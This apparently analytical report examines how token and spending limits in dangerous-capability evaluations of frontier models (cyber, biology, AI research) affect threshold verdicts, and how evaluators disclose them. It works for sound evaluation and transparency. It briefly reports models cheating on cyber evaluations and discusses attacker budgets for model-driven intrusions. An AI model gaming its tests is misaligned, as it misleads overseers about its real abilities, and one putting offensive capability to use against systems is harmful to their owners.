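The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and centers on Risk Reports, with provisions for publication and external review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes such reports but points out that they still depend largely on what the company reports about itself. Since April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request an external review. A reviewer could ask whether the company's test budgets were large enough.

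### Testing until success stops rising

Evaluators can avoid guessing at attackers' budgets by raising the spending cap until the success rate levels off. AISI leans towards this approach, arguing that policymakers and developers need estimates of the upper limit of a model's capabilities instead of results at a single budget.

Evaluators may be unable to reach the ceiling. All ten models in AISI's capture-the-flag data were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that scores levelled off for every generation of models, but mostly on sets of questions, which need far fewer tokens than a network attack. The ceiling could also exaggerate the danger. If a model succeeds only after $50,000 of spending, a criminal with $500 can't afford to use it for that task.

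The exaggeration is easy to correct. An evaluator who has the whole curve of success rate against spending can look up the rate at $500, although an agent told it has a $500 budget might perform differently. Stopping at $500 would leave the rate at $50,000 unknown. The expense is harder to deal with. Evaluators can save money by running only the tasks that bear on the threshold, and by stopping once the model has crossed it. But if the model is still below the threshold and still improving when the money runs out, someone has to decide how much further spending would be realistic.

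### Matching what an attacker could spend

CSIS would start from the attacker. It recommends separate tests for novices, experts, organizations and states, which implies a different budget for each.

The size of the token budget matters most in cyber, where an agent can carry out the whole attack on computers. Biological work also requires materials and practice at the bench, which more tokens can't supply. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI made no significant difference to whether people completed several stages of the work.

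In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made an early case for testing at an attacker's budget. They found that an attacker using only 8 hours of computing time on an H100, a data-center chip, could raise a cyber agent's success rate on the InterCode hacking tasks by more than 40% relative to the baseline. In *The "Bubble" of Risk*, Wei puts the cost at less than $36.

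That $36 is small by current standards, since GPT-6 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy cost twelve times as much. But the result shows why a cap on each run can leave out part of an attacker's spending. An attacker who pays to improve the agent itself can use it against every later target, and $36 spread over 100 targets is 36 cents each. Wei and colleagues also distinguished between systems that keep the effects of an agent's earlier actions and systems that don't. Where the effects persist, the attacker may be unable to spend the remaining money on retries.

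Nobody knows attackers' budgets precisely, and they depend on what the attackers stand to gain. The scenarios in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include an intrusion into the international financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences, for which someone might well spend millions. OpenAI also plans for attackers who take over a trusted customer's account, and the customer may then end up paying for the tokens. The best an evaluator can do is choose several plausible budgets and report a result for each, so that a decision-maker who disagrees with one can use another.

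### One budget for every model

Testing every model with the same budget, such as AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens for time horizons, makes models easy to compare. But it is a risky way to decide that a model falls below a risk threshold, because it understates the newest models' abilities the most.

An evaluator who tests with a small token budget can compensate by lowering the score that triggers concern. AISI's time horizon for frontier models was about seven times as long at 50 million tokens as at 2.5 million. A regulator worried about models that can do 8-hour tasks with 50 million tokens could therefore set the threshold at about 1.1 hours in a 2.5-million-token test. OpenAI does something similar with its "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests, fixed in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level.

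But the conversion factor differs between models and will probably grow, so evaluators would have to keep checking it with expensive runs on new models. A model just below the line would still need a longer test.

### Adding a margin for falling costs

A model may stay available for a year or more after its evaluation, and attackers will get more for their money over that time. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI ability falls about 73-fold per year. If costs fall by a factor *r* each year and the next evaluation is *T* years away, an evaluator who wants to cover an attacker with budget *B* should test at

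*B* × *r*^*T*.

For an attacker with $100 per target, this gives the following test budgets. The 9-fold and 900-fold rates are the lowest and highest in a range from Epoch AI that Ruiloba Portilla quotes.

| Yearly fall in cost | Next test in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | $170 | $300 | $900 |
| 73-fold | $290 | $850 | $7,300 |
| 900-fold | $550 | $3,000 | $90,000 |

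With a yearly interval, the highest budget is 100 times the lowest, so a developer could justify almost any margin. The 73-fold figure also tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, usually a newer one, so it is a poor guide to how fast attacks with the tested model will get cheaper. If a rival's cheap model can carry out the same attack, safeguards on the tested model won't prevent it.

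More frequent testing reduces the margin needed. With a test every three months, even the fastest rate calls for a margin of less than six times. Frequent testing doesn't work for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw them after a worrying result. Their margin needs to cover the whole period in which people are likely to use them.

A margin is also needed for better scaffolds, but there is no yearly rate of improvement on which to base it. OpenAI says it watches for new ways of getting more out of a model and reassesses its evaluations as needed. This is sensible but leaves a gap between the discovery of a better method and the next test.

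### The same results at $100, $10,000 and $1 million

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at breaking into more than half of a group of 20 simulated companies. The evaluator gives the model five runs at each company, with a spending cap of $500 per run. The results are as follows:

- At four companies, every run succeeds, at a cost of $60.
- At six companies, one run in five succeeds, at a cost of $300. The other four use the full $500, so the average attempt costs $460.
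- At ten companies, every run reaches the cap without succeeding.

The whole test costs about $40,000. Of 100 runs, 26 succeed, but the developer can't answer its question from that rate alone, because an attacker with enough money can try again.

| Attacker's budget per company | Companies expected to fall, from the successes seen | Most that the failures allow | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
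| $100 | 4 | About 5 | No |
| $10,000 | 10 | About 17 | Can't rule it out |
| $1 million | 10 | 20 | Can't rule it out |

With $100, the attacker gets into the four easy companies. At the other 16, none of the 80 runs succeeded at a cost of $100 or less. Those 80 failures are still compatible with an average success rate of 3.7%, which would add less than one company to the expected total.

With $10,000, the attacker can afford about 21 attempts at each of the six middle companies. If one attempt in five succeeds, at least one of the 21 will almost certainly work. The result for the ten hard companies is less certain. Fifty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8% per run. At that rate, 20 attempts at a company would have a 70% chance of at least one success, which would add about seven of the ten companies to the total.

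With $1 million, the attacker could make 2,000 attempts at each company, or do a few very long runs of a kind the evaluator never tried. The test results rule out almost nothing that such an attacker could do.

To narrow the range, the evaluator has to spend far more than the attacker. After *n* failures, the success rate could still be about 3/*n*. If each attempt costs *c*, an attacker with budget *B* gets *B*/*c* attempts, so the chance of at least one success is at most about

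(*B*/*c*) × (3/*n*) = 3*B*/(*nc*).

To put an upper limit of 10% on the attacker's chance of success at one company, the evaluator needs to spend about 30 times the attacker's budget without seeing a success. That is $3,000 for the $100 attacker, $300,000 for the $10,000 attacker and $30 million for the $1 million attacker. Spreading the runs over ten similar companies cuts the spending on each to a tenth, but the result then limits only the average chance across the ten.

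Nobody will spend $30 million per company on a test, so the developer needs a different argument about the richest attackers. At $100 an hour, $1 million pays for 10,000 hours of expert work, or about five years of one person working full time. If a human team with that much time could break into all 20 companies, a model that can do the same adds little, unless it works much faster or lets the attacker target many more companies at once. For this attacker, the evaluator should compare the model with the human team instead of trying to prove that the model would fail.

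So a developer worried only about attackers with $100 can clear the model, but perhaps not for long. If costs fall 73-fold in a year, $100 will buy what $7,300 buys today, which would be expected to get an attacker into almost ten of the 20 companies. A developer worried about attackers with $10,000 can't clear the model now. If it followed OpenAI's practice, it would treat the threshold as crossed.

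### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has faced a decision of this kind. On August 7, 2026, after looking at new internal results for only a few days, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

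Because OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out", it didn't first have to settle how much spending to assume. But acting on that standard delayed work, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that many Astra workloads were still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

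On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, after judging its new safeguards sufficient.

The evidence for that verdict was a set of successes, so the budgets matter less than they would for a failure. Whether the successes were genuine matters more. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort. But OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that.

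OpenAI's experts produced stronger evidence by having Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both with hardened security. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to give the model any ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. A 24-hour limit would have ended the browser run before Astra had a working attack.

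OpenAI disclosed these times, the reasoning effort and the maximum of 64 parallel subagents, but not the tokens used or the cost. In Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median solve cost about $10 an hour. At that rate, 41 hours would cost roughly $400 for a single agent and $26,000 if all 64 subagents were busy throughout. The true figure could be higher, because OpenAI used a very high reasoning effort. Even so, a small criminal group could probably have afforded the browser attack, which makes the Critical verdict more worrying than the definition alone would suggest.

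Irregular's outside tests found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That result alone could have supported a verdict below Critical, but OpenAI's successes outweigh it. The two groups may have used different targets, scaffolds or budgets. Without spending figures from either, outsiders can't tell how much the budgets contributed to the different results.

Budgets matter more for the thresholds that OpenAI decided Astra had not reached. One was the "High" level for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In one of the tests, PostTrainBench Lite, agents try to improve a small language model using one H100 chip. OpenAI gave them five hours, half the time allowed in the full version. An agent that needed eight hours to find a good training method would have scored badly. OpenAI warns that longer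 runs could bring out more ability in any of its tests, but we can't tell from such a general warning whether longer runs would have changed its decision on this threshold.

OpenAI already calculates an upper bound to account for refusals. On a biology test with an expert baseline of 80%, Astra scored 63%, but counting every refusal or evasive answer as a success raised the score to 90%, and OpenAI took the cautious reading. Evaluators could do the same with runs that hit a cap. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, 39% of the unsuccessful runs on TerminalBench reached the token cap, so counting those as successes would raise a score of about 66% to about 79%. The score on SWE-Bench Pro would barely change, because only 1% of unsuccessful runs there reached the cap. Such a bound covers only the runs that the cap stopped, but it is easy to calculate and shows whether the cap could have changed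 the verdict.

### Thresholds set in training compute

Some laws use the amount of training computation to determine which models they cover. OpenAI mentions such compute thresholds as one reason for keeping its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the EU, separate from its own rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, without testing the model.

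A model's training compute stays the same however much anyone later spends on running it, and that spending can replace some of the training. Ruiloba Portilla compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with ten times the training reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference in computation at use at 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. By either figure, a developer could stay under a legal limit on training compute, and users could make up for much of the missing training by paying for longer runs.

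Using more tokens can substitute for more training only up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla found that, for any given amount of training, scores eventually level off as a model uses more tokens, and that larger models tend to gain more from each extra token on harder benchmarks. Regulators can therefore still use a training limit as a rough way to choose which models to test, but not to decide how much an evaluator should spend on testing them.

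## What evaluators report about limits and unfinished runs

To judge whether a limit lowered a model's score, a reader needs to know the limit, how many runs reached it and how the evaluator scored those runs. In 2026, several evaluators published assessments of leading models that leave out some or all of this information.

### Four assessments compared

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. CAISI (2026) published the results in July, a week after Moonshot AI released the model. Two more assessments cover GPT-6 Astra. One is by Irregular, and the other is the system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model in September. The fourth is METR's time horizons page, where it last added a model in May.

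In the table, "not stated" means that the text gives no figure, although a chart may show one.

| Test | Limits | Runs per task | Unfinished or partial runs | Success curve | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: *The Last Ones* | 100 million tokens | 10 | Average step reached, plus a count of full solves | No | Not stated |
| CAISI: ExploitBench | Not stated | Not stated | Credit for milestones | No | Not stated |
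| Irregular: FrontierCyber | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Only relative to GPT-5.6 Sol |
| METR: time horizons | Token and time limits, sizes not stated | 6 | Restarts after faults | Only against human task length | Not stated |
| OpenAI: ExploitGym | Token cap, size not stated; no wall-clock limit | Not stated | No credit for partial progress | Yes, against output tokens | Not stated |
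| OpenAI: ExploitBench | Not stated | 5, pooled | Credit for milestones | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI: PostTrainBench Lite | 5 hours on one H100 chip | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the four organizations mentions a turn cap or a spending cap for these tests, or says whether success was still rising at the limit. METR comes closest, since it checks whether each model had enough tokens, but its page doesn't give the results. It publishes its raw data and analysis code, so outsiders can recalculate the horizons. METR also warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models. For example, it had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and a missing entry isn't evidence that a model is weak.

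CAISI's result on *The Last Ones* is the easiest to interpret. Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens and reached step 17 of 32 on average. The best US models completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts and reached step 28.5 on average. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 44.5%, but that result and the large gap in average steps together support CAISI's conclusion that Kimi K3 was well behind.

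Readers can't tell how the other nine attempts ended. AISI had found that GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, got stuck at step 11. Kimi K3 may have got stuck too, or it may have still been making progress when the tokens ran out. The difference matters because Moonshot was about to release Kimi K3's weights, and anyone could then run it for longer than the evaluators did.

Evaluators can disclose a limit briefly. In a July comparison of open and closed models, the AI Security Institute (AISI) stated in a chart caption that it used 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Readers who know how much AISI's scores rise with larger budgets can tell from the caption that these are low estimates.

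Irregular's results are harder to use. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, and it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. Unlike the average, the nine-of-ten figure can't be interpreted without knowing how many runs each scenario had. A model that succeeds in 10% of its runs has a 41% chance of at least one success in five runs, and a 96% chance in thirty.

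OpenAI's system card includes some of the missing details. According to the card, Irregular's agents had no public internet access, and Astra's cost per successful solution was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming equal token prices. Astra's actual token prices are 2.5 times as high as Sol's, so each solution would have cost a paying user about 83% as much as with Sol.

### The same benchmark counted in different ways

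OpenAI's score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI reports that the most capable models in its comparison reached the final milestone, running code of their choice on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. These figures alone don't show that Astra is about twice as good.

OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw. The model gets full credit if any attempt achieves code execution. Otherwise, it gets credit for every milestone that at least one attempt reached. CAISI doesn't state how many attempts its figures cover. If they come from single attempts, and a model had the same 49% chance of success on every flaw, five attempts would produce at least one success on about 96% of the flaws. Pooling alone could explain almost the whole gap.

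Extra attempts probably don't explain the whole gap, because results tend to cluster by task, and a model that always fails on half of the flaws gains nothing on them by trying again. Astra also came out after CAISI's assessment and did much better than its predecessor on other tests. Still, a reader would need Astra's single-attempt results to know how much of the gap comes from the extra attempts.

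OpenAI handles repeated attempts better on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. It reports success for one attempt and for the best of four, and gives the total tokens for all four attempts, so readers can see the extra token use. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, and Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens.

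Refusals cause similar confusion in biology. In OpenAI's test on 322 virology questions from the nonprofit SecureBio, Astra scored 55.8% with refusals counted as failures and 63.1% with them counted as successes. SecureBio excluded refused questions when scoring its own tests of Astra. Applying that rule to OpenAI's results would give about 60.2%. All three figures are far above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, so the choice of rule doesn't affect whether Astra exceeds it.

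On ProtocolQA, where the model has to find errors in laboratory procedures, counting refusals as successes raises Astra's score from 41.4% to 45.4%. Both scores are below the 54% threshold, so refusals didn't decide the outcome. Readers could make the same check for agent tests if OpenAI reported how many runs hit a limit.

### What a reader can learn from one system-card result

Disclosing limits and unfinished runs matters most when a developer concludes that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI reached that conclusion about Astra's ability to speed up AI research. One of its tests uses 41 real bugs that came up in OpenAI's own experiments and took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 bugs, and that this was below its indicative threshold for the "High" level.

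A reader can conclude that Astra solves at least about three quarters of these bugs under OpenAI's conditions. More tokens or time should only raise that figure. A reader can also reasonably conclude that Astra is better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol, if both models had the same limits.

The verdict itself is much harder to check. OpenAI's description of the test gives no token cap, time limit or number of attempts, and doesn't explain how the nine failures ended. Consider two possibilities:

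- In all nine cases, Astra submitted a wrong diagnosis with most of its budget left. A higher cap would then have changed nothing.
- In all nine cases, Astra was still investigating when it reached the cap. With a higher cap it might have solved all 41.

The score of 78.05% could reflect bugs the model was unable to solve or runs that a cap stopped early. The second explanation is plausible because a flat cap tends to stop the longest tasks first, and some of these bugs took researchers days. OpenAI takes the result to mean that research debugging is "not fully solved", but that follows only if the model was unable to solve the remaining bugs.

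The text doesn't give the threshold either. If it were 85%, three more solved bugs would have crossed it. The sample of 41 bugs is also small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 63% to 88%. None of this shows that OpenAI's verdict, which it based on several tests, was wrong. But OpenAI could have helped readers judge whether the budget might have affected the result by reporting how many of the nine failures had hit a limit.

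### A cost beside every score

Reports on general benchmarks sometimes disclose more about spending than reports on dangerous capability tests do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the agent must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists a dollar cost with each score, for six levels of reasoning effort and two scaffolds. The standard scaffold keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

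| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

With either scaffold, tests at maximum effort cost the least, presumably because an agent that thinks harder about each move wastes fewer moves. With the standard scaffold, an evaluator who lowered the effort from the maximum to save money would have paid more for a worse result. If ARC Prize had capped each complete test at $30,000, the standard scaffold could have finished only at maximum effort, while the other scaffold would have finished at every effort level.

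A total cost doesn't replace the other disclosures. In its post, ARC Prize doesn't give a per-game limit or say how much it spent on games the agent never solved. It reports that the scaffold with preserved reasoning used 49% fewer tokens than the standard scaffold, but only for games that both solved. That comparison of efficiency is fair, but it leaves out the failures on which the standard scaffold may have used the most tokens.

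### What evaluators should report

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report capability as a function of the computation used in the test, state their protocol, and compare generations of models over the same range of budgets. They want results from both ends of that range, to show what a well-funded attacker could achieve and what people with little money could.

The four assessments follow these recommendations unevenly. OpenAI follows the first on ExploitGym by plotting success against output tokens. None of the four fully follows the second. CAISI follows the third on *The Last Ones* by comparing Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 at the same 100-million-token limit. Its overall ranking compares models less consistently, because Kimi K3's position is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions also draw on tests of other skills. CAISI acknowledges this and gives Kimi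 K3 a wider margin of error.

Evaluators need to state the token cap on a chart of progress over several years as much as beside a single score, because the cap also affects how fast models seem to improve.

Evaluators should also report how many apparent successes they rejected. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR has people review suspicious runs before it finalizes the scores. On ExploitGym, OpenAI uses an AI judge to check that the agent exploited the intended flaw. A high success rate is less convincing if the evaluator mentions no such check.

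The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes GPT-6 Astra's record on Zero Energy with the phrase "in every completed run", which makes it sound perfect. AISI could have written "11 of 12 runs, with one lost to a server fault" but didn't, whereas EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) mentioned the interrupted run. AISI was clearer about the safeguards, warning in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it had disabled them and that the results don't reflect public use.

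### Reasons for saying less

Security is the best reason to withhold details. OpenAI didn't name the browser or operating system that Astra broke into, because some users may not have installed a fix yet. Irregular gave only general descriptions of the flaws it found. Evaluators also need to protect their tests. According to Constantin, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and later models could learn its attack paths if AISI published them.

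These are reasons to keep the attacks and the tasks secret, but publishing a token cap or a count of crashed runs doesn't reveal a flaw. Costs are a harder case, since criminals could learn from a median of $168 per solve that an attack may be affordable. But an attacker with access to the model could find that out by trying, so secrecy would mainly keep the figure from defenders and regulators.

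Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding these figures. Token counts can show competitors how efficient a model is, but OpenAI already publishes charts of success against output tokens, and its customers can measure their own use. The argument is stronger before a release, when neither the price nor the token use is public. In that case, a tester could give the figures to the developer and regulators first, and publish them once the model is out.

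McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that testing a wide range of budgets is costly, and a small evaluator may not be able to afford runs of 100 million tokens. But reporting the cap it used costs nothing. If it logged the token count at each success, it can also plot success rate against token budget up to that cap without new runs.

Testers can easily disclose that they ran short of time. In OpenAI's system card, AISI states that it couldn't complete its agent tests of how well people can monitor Astra, and that limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis. Without that statement, readers might have assumed that Astra had passed those tests.

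### A model disclosure

The example below uses an invented model and set of hacking tasks. The developer's threshold is a 50% success rate within 50 million tokens. The headline score is 44%, which looks safely below the threshold.

It is unclear whether 16 of the 200 runs would have succeeded within 50 million tokens, because six had server faults, four reached the wall-clock limit, four ended in refusals and two involved cheating. If all 16 had succeeded, the success rate would be 52%. The 64 runs that used all their tokens are failures at this budget, but they might have succeeded with a larger one.

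| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Pre-release version of November 2, tested November 4–14, safeguards off |
| Tasks | 40 hacking tasks, 5 runs each, 200 runs in total |
| Setup | Command line and Python, no internet access, compaction at 130,000 tokens, feedback on each submission |
| Token cap | 50 million per run, counting all input (cached input included), output and reasoning |
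| Other limits | 48 hours per run, 10 minutes per tool call, no turn cap or spending cap |
| How runs ended | 88 successes, 64 token cap, 22 gave up, 10 repetition guard, 6 server faults, 4 wall-clock limit, 4 refusals, 2 cheating |
| Reruns | None |
| Success rate | 44%; possible range 44–52%, depending on the 16 unknown outcomes |
| Margin of error | 30–58% (95% interval for similar tasks, based on the 44%) |
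| Success curve | 8% at 1 million tokens, 20% at 5 million, 28% at 10 million, 37% at 25 million, 44% at 50 million |
| Still rising at the cap? | Yes, by 7 points over the last doubling |
| Tasks solved | 19 in at least two runs, 4 in one run, 17 never |
| Cost | $3,400 in total, $17 per run, $39 per success, at prices on November 14 |
| Verdict | Threshold not ruled out at 50 million tokens; larger budgets not tested |
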